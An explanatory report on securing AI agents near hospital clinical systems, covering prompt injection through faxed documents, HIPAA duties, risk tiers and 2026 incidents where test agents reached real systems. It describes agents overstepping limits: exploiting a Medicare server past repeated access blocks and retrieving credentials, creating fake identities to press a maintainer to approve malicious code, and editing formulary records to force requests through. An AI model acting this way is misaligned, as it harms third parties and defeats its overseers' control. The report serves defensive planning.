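# Security controls for healthcare AI agents: testing, procurement and deployment near clinical systems

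## Clinical AI agents and the ways they can do harm

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and acts through software tools, as well as producing text. A chatbot might summarise a discharge letter for a doctor, while an agent can also check the letter against the patient's medication list, draft an order for a missing drug and message the ward. Hospitals and other healthcare organisations are testing and deploying agents on clinical systems, the software that staff use in care. The main clinical system is the electronic health record (EHR), which holds patients' charts and orders; others include laboratory, imaging, pharmacy and scheduling systems. Security controls for agents are the tests, access limits and approval rules that determine what an agent can reach, what it can do there on its own and how fast staff can stop it. The need for these controls became clear in 2026, when agents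 under test reached real systems, including an Australian Medicare portal.

A hypothetical hospital with 400 beds and 500,000 patient records is considering an agent for prior authorisation, the approval that a US insurer requires before it will pay for certain drugs, scans and operations. At present a clerk or nurse opens the chart, looks up the insurer's criteria, finds the notes that show the patient meets them, fills in a form and sends it off. The agent would do this 300 times a day. There is a good case for automating the work, because it is tedious and delays hurt patients. But the software would have access to all 500,000 charts, while a day's requests concern at most 300 patients, or 0.06% of the total.

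### How an agent reaches the health record

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a patient's chart itself, so a program around it does that. The program sends the model its task, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model then produces either an answer in prose or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs. If the model produces a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

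For a scan of a patient's lower back, the loop might run a dozen times. The agent makes separate calls to fetch the doctor's order, the patient's insurance plan and the insurer's criteria, which might require six weeks of physiotherapy first. It finds no record of physiotherapy in the hospital's own notes, so it searches the scanned documents and finds a letter faxed by an outside physiotherapy clinic. It copies the dates into the form, attaches the letter and submits the request.

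Many EHRs accept calls of this kind through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that other software may make. The usual standard is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a chart into typed records such as a medication request, a laboratory observation or a document. The hospital gives the agent's program an account and an access token, whose scope determines which data and operations the EHR will permit. If an insurer offers only a website, the agent may have to log in, read the screen and click as a clerk would. A login created for a clerk often gives access to far more than the agent needs for one task.

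Because the program holds the access keys, the hospital can have it refuse a call whatever text the model produces. The security risk is that everything a tool returns joins the same stream of text as the hospital's instructions, so a sentence in the physiotherapy clinic's letter reaches the model in the same way as an order from the hospital.

### Four designs

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) gives US healthcare voluntary guidance on these systems. The council (HSCC) is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector, and almost 500 providers, insurers, manufacturers and technology companies belong to its cybersecurity working group. The guide is expert advice, and its clinical scenarios are illustrations rather than case reports. It describes four ways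 to build an agent, which the hospital could apply to its own problem as follows.

| Design | Example from the Health Sector Coordinating Council | Prior authorisation built this way |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with tools | A documentation assistant that looks up a patient's medication list | A clerk asks for evidence of physiotherapy; the agent searches the chart and the clerk does the rest |
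| Multi-step agent | A prior-authorisation agent that reviews the record, identifies the criteria, gathers documents and submits | The agent takes each request from chart to insurer without stopping |
| Several cooperating agents | Scheduling, triage and documentation agents that manage patient intake together | One agent reads charts, another applies the insurer's criteria and another files the request |
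| Agent that pauses for a person | An agent that drafts a referral package and waits for a clinician's approval | The agent prepares the request; a nurse checks it and releases it |

The designs overlap, since a hospital can add a pause to any of them, but they differ in how far an error can spread. With a single lookup, a person sees the result before anything else happens. In a multi-step agent, a date misread at the fourth step can become a false statement to an insurer at the tenth. When agents cooperate, one with narrow access may also be able to call one with broad access. The Health Sector Coordinating Council gives the example of a documentation agent that gets an administrative agent to change system settings. A compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to other agents through the same channel.

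If a nurse needs five minutes to check each request before the agent submits it, 300 requests take 25 hours, or about a full working day for three people. The Health Sector Coordinating Council rules out treating a review of a sample the next morning as equivalent. On its five-level scale of autonomy, an automated prior-authorisation agent belongs at Level 3 (partial autonomy) or higher even if a person reviews its decisions afterwards, because the agent has already acted by then. The council also separates autonomy, meaning how much a system decides without a person, from capability, meaning what the system is able to do. A Level 2 system with tools may be more dangerous than a Level 3 system without them. Both autonomy and capability affect an agent's risk tier, which sets how strict its controls must be.

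### Three sources of harm

Suppose a hospital's AI agent sends an insurer a request for a knee scan with another patient's psychiatric history attached. A faxed document may have contained an instruction to attach it. The agent may have found no supporting evidence in the right chart and searched others, or the model may have confused two patients with the same surname. The insurer sees the same error in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy, and without good logs the hospital will struggle to identify the cause.

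Outsiders who cause an agent to do harm usually use prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. In one scenario from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, injected text causes a triage agent to misjudge a case's severity, so a patient who needs a doctor immediately might be left to wait. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If an injection works one time in a hundred and each attempt is independent, someone who sends a hundred faxes has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that shows 99% resistance is therefore little reassurance when another fax costs almost nothing to send.

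An agent can also exceed its authority without any attacker involved. The Health Sector Coordinating Council gives an example close to the hospital's own plan, in which a prior-authorisation agent modifies formulary records without approval. (A formulary is the list of drugs that a hospital stocks or an insurer covers.) This could happen if a request fails because of a drug's status on the list, and the agent's account has permission to edit the list, so the agent changes the status to get the request through. Removing that permission would prevent the edit even if the model ignored an instruction to leave the formulary alone.

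Ordinary error may well be the most frequent source of harm, though it is the least dramatic. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing statements that are fluent, plausible and false. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's scenarios include an invented dosage and model output that flows into the EHR's order entry without a check. Together, these would send a wrong dose to the pharmacy. Access limits do little to prevent such errors, because the agent makes them while doing things its account allows. The same clinical question can also get different answers on different occasions, so one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next. At 300 requests a day, an error rate of 1% means three faulty requests daily and about 1,100 a year. Some would take a clerk a phone call to fix, while others would delay treatment or put a false statement about a patient in an insurer's files.

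These causes can also combine. A successful injection does more harm when the agent has more access than it needs, and a staff member who has reviewed 200 correct requests may approve a faulty one.

### Why prompt injection is a practical problem in hospitals

Hospitals mostly cannot guard against injected text by keeping an AI agent away from outsiders' documents, as companies sometimes can. Other practices send referral letters, old charts and test results by fax or as electronic files, and patients write to their care team through a web portal. For this reason, the Health Sector Coordinating Council considers indirect injection particularly dangerous in healthcare. In indirect injection, the instructions reach the agent inside such material instead of coming from its user. Intake forms and clinical notes can also carry such instructions.

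When a hospital receives a fax, text-recognition software converts the image to text, and a clerk files the result in the chart. A search of the chart, perhaps months later, then returns that text alongside the hospital's own notes, with little to show that a stranger wrote it. The sender needs only a fax number, which hospitals publish. White text on a white page, which can hide words in some electronic documents, does not survive faxing, but a sender doesn't need to hide a sentence on page 37 of a forwarded chart if nobody reads that page.

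Filtering out malicious instructions is hard because legitimate clinical documents are also full of instructions. "Stop warfarin five days before the procedure" and "please send the complete record to our office" are normal in letters between clinics. A filter that removes every command will also remove medical facts, and one that looks only for crude phrases will miss a malicious request worded like an ordinary referral. Database engineers dealt with a similar weakness by sending commands and data through separate channels. Developers can label a document as data when they pass it to a language model, but the model still processes the label and the document as one sequence, with no guarantee that it will treat them differently.

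The prior-authorisation agent needs to read outside documents because they often contain the evidence of earlier treatment. It also reads confidential charts and sends patient data outside the hospital as part of its normal job, so an attacker could use an injected instruction to misuse the tools the agent already has. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends filtering inputs, separating instructions from data and checking outputs, but claims only that this combination can help. The hospital should therefore assume that some injected text will get through and limit what it can do. For example, if the program sends documents only to a fixed list of insurers, a manipulated agent cannot send a chart to an address in a fax, though it could still send an insurer the wrong chart.

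### The legal duties behind the controls

In the United States, the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers information about identifiable patients, called protected health information. HIPAA's Privacy Rule sets a minimum-necessary standard, which requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient data it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires. Disclosures to another provider for treatment are exempt. Prior authorisation counts as payment, so the standard applies to the hospital's agent, and a request for a knee scan does not normally justify sending the whole chart. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) explains that the rule generally treats all protected health information alike, including genetic data, with psychotherapy notes as an exception, so the law gives little help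 in identifying sensitive material. HIPAA's Security Rule also requires the hospital to be able to record and examine activity, including an agent's, in systems that contain electronic patient data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart have a similar requirement, called data minimisation, with no general exemption for treatment, and they also require organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance.

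Both US duties are in force in December 2026, but the rules around them are changing. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November that take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from the Government Accountability Office. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*), so the deadline is in mid-July. HHS's 2021 proposal for these amendments included an exception to the minimum necessary standard for coordinating an individual patient's care. A hospital should read the final text before relying on any such exception, and should not assume that it would cover a request for payment.

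HHS moved its target for finalising changes to the Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The proposal would require penetration tests and compliance audits every year and vulnerability scans every six months, and McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* notes that these would be the first modifications since 2013. Hospitals are therefore connecting agents to patient records under a rule that predates agents and has no provisions specific to them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council goes further than the rule's general wording by saying that each audit trail entry should identify both the agent that acted and the person who authorised its operation, and that no agent should work under a shared human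 account.

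## The 2026 cases in which test agents reached real systems

In June and July 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems that had no part in the tests. At least four such cases became public that year. AI developers and specialist evaluators ran the tests, and none of the agents worked for a hospital. But one agent entered a server at the agency that runs Australia's Medicare while looking up a spending statistic, a task much closer to everyday office work than to hacking.

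### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to the national audit office (ANAO). The public can look up Medicare statistics on one of Services Australia's websites.

OpenAI's agent went to that website for a single figure. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions that users might ask, and expects the models to answer from published statistics. This question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental and for internal use, and did not have the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

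Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events, much of it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote and read back a small test file. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* adds that the agent bypassed repeated access blocks.

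| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
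| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) uses that date, so it counts 84 days to the email.

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 95 days. The 54 days to recognition are an upper limit, because the documents show only that a record existed by 12 August. OpenAI found the activity while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, a search it began after a July incident at another company, Hugging Face. It therefore had evidence of the entry for weeks before it recognised what had happened. It then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary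 findings sooner.

Services Australia also lost some time because the email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found it almost 36 hours after it arrived, although the agency has a security operations centre that works around the clock. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. In 2024, the national auditor judged the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", as CyberMaterial's *Australia's Cybersecurity Agencies Reform* (2024) reported.

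OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that it did not appear to have obtained personal details. That is plausible, since the website was built to publish totals. But OpenAI has already changed its account of whether the model accessed credentials (passwords, keys and similar secrets). In an email on 10 September, it reported no evidence that the model had done so. In a public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An investigation was still under way in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

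OpenAI also found activity at other Australian bodies when it searched its records, and some of it was much less serious. The material that agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey totals and configuration details. OpenAI could not tell how much of this the department meant to make accessible.

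On 29 September OpenAI discovered that agents had also accessed non-public historical bushfire data through a New South Wales government website, the sixth Australian government site it notified. It told the state government after a 48-hour review, far faster than in the Medicare case. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) reports that the whole search covers 50 petabytes of data.

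In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. The company has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, and is setting up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament in October.

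### The Australian government's review

In September, the government commissioned the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to conduct a rapid review with several other agencies. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November and published the full report later. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, but calls the company's engagement since then constructive.

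PM&C also found weaknesses on the government's side. Agencies had good procedures for malicious cyber activity, but had not designed them to recognise an incident like this one, in which there was no attacker and a company's software had been searching for a number. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. A hospital could have the same trouble if its incident plan starts by asking who the attacker is.

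PM&C considers existing security fundamentals essential to prevention. It wants agencies to retire old technology, expose fewer systems to the internet and use AI more in their defences. It expects further incidents, and considers this one more important for what it revealed about the country's preparedness than for any damage.

Many of the recommendations ask officials to consider or explore measures such as mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time and protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Officials will also examine a possible "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. The government plans to introduce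 AI legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Until then, EconoTimes notes, the review creates no new reporting duty and sets no date for one. A hospital that wants prompt notice from an AI supplier has to ask for it in the contract.

### Three other cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the primary account. The institute was running an evaluation, which is a planned test of what an agent can do and how it behaves. The agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. AISI did 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

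In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

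Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but that figure is a poor guide to how often such a model would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general network monitoring alerted AISI's security team to unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, the team had ended the runs and isolated the machines. It briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Live monitoring of the evaluation itself could have caught the behaviour sooner, but AISI had none in place.

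AISI offers several possible causes without settling on one. In some runs, mistakes in the set-up made the task look impossible within the rules, which may have pushed agents towards illegitimate routes. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The prompt named the networks that agents could attack but did not specify what they were forbidden to do on the internet. The institute wrote in its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that "clearer instruction might have clarified the scope" and prevented the behaviour. It cannot yet say how far the models processed the exercise as fiction, although at one point their output referred to the "real" GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

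The second evaluator was Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. OpenAI (2026) described the case in a post on 4 August, drawing on Irregular's investigation. Irregular meant the models to have no internet access and told them so, but a configuration error connected its test network to the internet. The name it had invented for a practice target also happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

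OpenAI says the model mistook the website for part of the simulation. Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's own data, but it has reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. The post omits the dates of the test and of Irregular's discovery of the problem, so readers cannot calculate the delay from it.

OpenAI's own post is the primary account of the July incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* appears to summarise the same incident, in which an OpenAI agent reached the open web during a test and hacked a prominent startup by itself. The incident prompted OpenAI to search its old records. Without that search, the June entry in the Medicare case might have stayed unnoticed for much longer.

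| Case | Intended boundary | What failed | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Use published statistics only | The agent had live internet access, the portal had a weakness, and OpenAI did not catch the activity at the time | OpenAI, while searching old records | Up to 54 days to recognise; 83 days to notify |
| UK AI Security Institute | Attack only the simulated networks; use the internet to fetch tools | Internet access was too broad, the rules for using it were unclear, and no monitoring covered the evaluation as it ran | The institute's security team | About 3 days to detect; about 1 hour more to contain |
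| Irregular | Stay inside a simulated network with no internet access | A configuration error opened the internet, and the practice target shared a real website's name | Irregular | Unclear; it told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Hugging Face | Stay within the test | The agent reached the open web and entered a company's systems | Unclear | Unclear |

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

One view is that well-known security measures would have prevented these cases. The Australian government was already advising its agencies to use such measures before it learned of the Medicare breach. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warns that advanced AI makes known vulnerabilities, old systems and careless security practices more dangerous. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the same advice said agencies could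 stay protected without access to the most advanced models.

Several of these cases involved familiar security weaknesses or precautions. The Medicare server accepted instructions from someone with no account, and the Victorian health department's reporting system had an exposed key. Irregular's models would have stayed in the simulation if the simulation's network had matched its design. In the AISI case, an ordinary code review stopped the worst attempt. A member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, as security trainers have advised for decades.

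The most useful comparison is between the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent tried and failed to get non-public data, and Services Australia, where the same agent later succeeded while working on the same task. The comparison isn't controlled, since the agent may have tried harder at Services Australia, but it suggests that sound access controls can stop an agent of this kind.

The case also shows the limits of the institute's controls, which protected the institute, but the agent then found a weaker system elsewhere. Whoever runs an agent is responsible for everything it can reach, including systems whose security they have never inspected, and cannot leave it to the owners of those systems to stop the agent.

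AISI and Irregular could have restricted the agents' network access, which is also a standard measure and would probably have contained the agents. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It had allowed open access here because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The Medicare case would have been harder to prevent with a list of permitted sites. OpenAI's agent needed the web for its research, and a list for a question about Australian medicine spending would very likely have included the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI needed a way to stop the agent when it went from reading the portal's public pages to running commands on the server. A program that allowed only ordinary page requests might have done this, as might a monitor that checked each action during the run.

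These incidents support designing security controls around agents. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the UK minister for AI's statement to parliament, describes a pattern in the incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In each, people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further involvement, and it acted in ways they had not anticipated. Security staff usually look for intruders or employees who abuse their access. An agent that has a legitimate assignment but tries to get around refusals fits neither description, and its first few steps can look like normal work.

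A control for this could be as simple as having the program that runs the agent's tool calls record every refusal, block further attempts to reach the same data by another route, and hand the task to a person, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. It is unproven in these cases because none of the organisations is known to have had such a rule. It would not have helped Irregular, whose model attacked the wrong target without meeting a refusal.

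Instructions are a weaker remedy. Clearly stating what is out of bounds takes almost no effort and may well have prevented some of the behaviour at AISI, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. But Irregular's models had been told something false about their network, and instructions cannot correct a wrong cable or firewall setting. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. In some of its runs, only a person's alertness kept the agent from succeeding.

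Both views have official support. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists enforceable containment and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in current regulation, while PM&C and AISI continue to stress security basics. The cases suggest that the basics could have prevented most of the entries, but that the larger problem is that they don't prompt anyone to look at what an agent is doing. Patching the Medicare server would have kept this agent out of it, but OpenAI would still have taken up to 54 days to notice what the agent had tried.

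### What carries over to hospitals

Nobody can use these cases to estimate the chance that a hospital's agent will break into a system. OpenAI was using an experimental model without its full safeguards, and AISI had removed protections that public products have. AISI and Irregular had also asked their agents to carry out attacks, which no hospital would ask of an agent that handles insurance forms. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

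The Medicare task is more relevant to the hypothetical hospital because it was so ordinary. The hospital's prior-authorisation agent would also routinely look for facts in other organisations' systems, and it would often fail to find them, for example because an insurer's website rejected its login or a clinic's record was closed to it. The OpenAI agent had to find a weakness before it could read anything private, but the hospital's agent would start with legitimate access to 500,000 charts. When blocked, it might therefore use another patient's record or a clerk's saved password instead. Neither requires any hacking skill, and both might look normal in a log.

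Slow detection would also do more harm in a hospital. At 300 requests a day, the agent would handle 16,200 requests in 54 days and 24,900 in 83. If it had found a bad workaround on the first day, staff would have to check all of them, and some would have led to irreversible treatment decisions. AISI's hour from detection to containment is a reasonable target for a hospital, but the agent would already have handled 900 requests in the three days before detection.

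A hospital that has no agent of its own can still be affected by someone else's. Its patient portals, booking pages and research sites are on the public internet, where an agent belonging to a company on another continent could reach them. The first warning may be an email to a general address on a Friday night. If staff read that inbox only on weekdays, the warning could wait longer than OpenAI's did.

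The hospital also should not treat the first warning as complete. Someone who relied on OpenAI's email of 10 September would have seen no reason to replace any passwords or keys, and would have learned 18 days later that the agent had retrieved some. Replacing every credential on an affected server straight away is tedious and may turn out to be unnecessary, but leaving a stolen key in use while the developer finishes its investigation is much worse.

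## Listing agents, ranking their risk and deciding which actions need approval

A hospital can only limit the agents it knows about, so the first step is to list them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a single register of every AI system, with extra entries for those that can use tools. The register might look like this for the hypothetical hospital's prior-authorisation agent.

| What to record | Entry for the prior-authorisation agent |
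|---|---|
| Owner | A named manager who answers for what the agent does |
| Purpose and limits | Prepares requests for drugs, scans and operations; handles no appeals and has no contact with patients |
| Supplier and versions | The supplier, the exact version of the underlying model and the version of the system prompt |
| Tools | Chart search, document retrieval, form filling and submission; which of these change anything, and whether staff can undo the change |
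| Data | 500,000 charts within reach; at most 300 needed each day |
| Identities | Every account, key, token and certificate that the agent uses |
| Other agents | Any agent that it can call or take instructions from |
| Override | Who can stop it, how long that takes and whether stopping it halts a request already under way |
| Review | Risk tier, autonomy level and date of the last assessment |

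The register includes the model version because a supplier can replace the model without the hospital buying or installing anything, and earlier tests would then describe a system that is no longer running. The list of identities matters most when the hospital retires the agent, since a key missing from the register may keep working for years. Recording the underlying model also helps the hospital see how far one fault could spread, because seven products from seven suppliers may all depend on the same model.

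### Finding agents that nobody approved

Some AI tools will be missing from a hospital's register because staff use them without permission. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore notified 3,182 patients that an employee had uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The uploaded spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September. It may have included names, record numbers and medications, but no Social Security numbers (*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients*, 2026). The hospital discovered the upload in an internal review, had the employee delete the file and the conversation, and asked the AI company to delete the data too. Without a contract, a hospital has little means of checking that such a company has complied.

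In that case a person chose to upload the file, but an agent can disclose data without anyone making that choice. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 incident at an Ontario hospital in which an Otter meeting agent joined a physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. The agent transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital.

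Unapproved use of AI tools seems common. Bettelheim also reports a 2026 survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. That figure is the share of officials who reported the practice, not the share of tools that lack approval. In the same survey, 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Imprivata ran the survey, and it sells identity management for AI agents, so it benefits when hospitals worry about them. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a report covering all industries from Okta, another identity company, found that 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used, while 52% of employees admitted using some without approval.

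The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests starting the search by interviewing department heads, though interviews will find only the tools people are willing to mention. The IT team can look for others in the EHR's list of connected applications, expense claims and network logs of traffic to AI services. Each source has gaps. A network log might show an upload from a hospital computer but not one from a doctor's own phone, and the Ontario agent came in through a calendar. Suppliers also add AI features to software a hospital already has, sometimes in an automatic update, so there may be no purchase to prompt a review.

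The council notes that some staff use unapproved tools because they find the rules too restrictive. Staff are more likely to follow a ban if they have an approved alternative. In a July message to staff, Fox and Whetstine (2026), the chief executive and chief information officer of USA Health in Alabama, barred uploads of patient data to unapproved platforms and named several tools already available. Many hospitals are less clear about which tools staff can use. Among clinicians who knew of their organisation's AI policies, only 51% were aware of a list of approved and unapproved tools, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. Just 22% said that a policy set out how responsibilities were divided between clinicians and AI.

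Approval of a project doesn't determine which tools people may use in it. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that in May 2026 someone inadvertently uploaded a file of patient information to an external AI platform during a study that an ethics board had approved.

### Risk tiers and autonomy levels

Once an agent is on the register, the hospital gives it a risk tier. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's scoring template rates five factors from 0 to 3 each. A total of 0 to 4 is Low, 5 to 8 Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 to 15 Critical.

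One of the factors is autonomy, which the council divides into five levels. At Level 1 (assisted intelligence), software might alert a clerk to a missing document. At Level 2 (augmented intelligence), it could prepare a whole request, but a person must approve it. A Level 3 system (partial autonomy) submits requests within set bounds while a person supervises and can step in. A Level 4 system (high autonomy) refers only exceptional cases to a person. A Level 5 system (full autonomy) has no human oversight, and the council considers this level theoretical in clinical care.

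The prior-authorisation agent could score as follows, depending on whether a nurse approves each request before it goes out.

| Factor | Agent submits by itself | Nurse approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety impact | 2 (a faulty request can delay treatment) | 2 |
| Influence over clinical decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 (Level 3) | 1 (Level 2) |
| Sensitivity of the data | 3 (patient data at scale) | 3 |
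| Risk of bias | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9, High | 8, Medium |

These scores are judgements, and someone who gave patient safety a 1 would get Medium in both columns. As scored here, the nurse's approval lowers the tier even though the agent's account can reach the same data. The council also lets Medium-risk agents carry out pre-approved routine actions with only periodic human review. A hospital could therefore add an approval step to get a lower tier, then use the lower tier to justify dropping the step. It can avoid this by scoring the agent as if nobody approved its actions.

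The template also doesn't score what an agent is able to do, even though the council separates that from autonomy. If the hospital gave this agent permission to delete charts, its total would still be 9. An agent that only sorts incoming faxes into three work queues, without human approval, has more autonomy than one that needs a nurse's approval for every step but runs on an account that can edit any chart. The fax sorter's worst error is a fax in the wrong queue, while the other agent could corrupt thousands of records if a software fault let it past the approval step. A simple correction is to set a minimum tier based on the most damaging action an agent's account permits.

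The council's policy template offers a second way to classify agents, and it puts this one in a higher tier. Its criteria for the Critical tier include large-scale patient data, which surely covers access to 500,000 charts. It is safer to use the higher tier until the hospital has restricted the agent's access, for example to patients with an open request. Narrower access should lower the tier because it limits the damage even when the reviewer is tired.

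The tier then determines the minimum controls. Each row in this table adds to the one above it.

| Tier | Typical agent | Who clears it for use | Controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Administrative, no patient data | Entry in the register is enough | Log of actions, defined set of tools, periodic review |
| Medium | Operational, limited patient data | The department | Human authorisation to change records, quarterly review of access |
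| High | Close to clinical work, uses patient data | The governance committee reviews it | A person involved in clinical actions, real-time monitoring for anomalies, yearly tests by people who try to make it misbehave |
| Critical | Clinical, direct effect on patients | The governance committee must approve it | Human approval of each consequential action, continuous monitoring, a formal analysis of threats, drills in containing the agent |

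### Who makes the decisions

The manager who wants an agent has a reason to rate it as low-risk. The Health Sector Coordinating Council has the security team and the business owner assign the risk tier together and makes the chief information security officer accountable for the result. It also wants clinical, security and privacy staff to have a say in every AI decision at hospitals of any size. Clinicians need authority over decisions that affect care, not just an advisory role.

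In a hospital with under 200 beds, an existing patient safety or compliance committee can take on the work, with one executive coordinating it part-time. The council suggests a separate AI committee only once the hospital passes its own threshold, such as five active AI systems or any system rated High or Critical. Under the second criterion, a small hospital whose only AI system is this prior-authorisation agent might need a committee at once. Sharing a committee with neighbouring hospitals might be more realistic, though each hospital would remain responsible for its own agent.

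The hypothetical 400-bed hospital falls in the middle group, for which the council recommends a standing subcommittee with clinical, security, privacy and legal members. The subcommittee refers High and Critical cases to its parent committee or to executives. The council recommends that hospitals with 500 beds or more have a dedicated committee that reports to the board, with separate groups for clinical, security, ethics and supplier reviews.

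These groups will sometimes disagree, such as when a department badly wants an agent that has an unresolved security problem. If the problem could endanger patients and nobody has mitigated it, the council says to reject the agent, whatever its clinical benefit. For lesser risks, the committee can accept the agent for now, but it must record the decision, add compensating controls and set a timetable for a permanent fix.

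The council's model charter calls for monthly committee meetings, but its policy template requires only quarterly ones. A department that has to wait three months for an answer may well go ahead without approval.

### What the prior-authorisation agent may do

Six principles from the Health Sector Coordinating Council help to turn an agent's risk tier into rules for everyday work. An agent should have only the tools, data and actions that its purpose requires. A person must authorise consequential actions. The agent's program must log every action in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct events. Staff must be able to halt the agent partway through a task. When several agents work together, the hospital has to assess what they can do as a group. No agent may change its own instructions, tools or settings without human authorisation.

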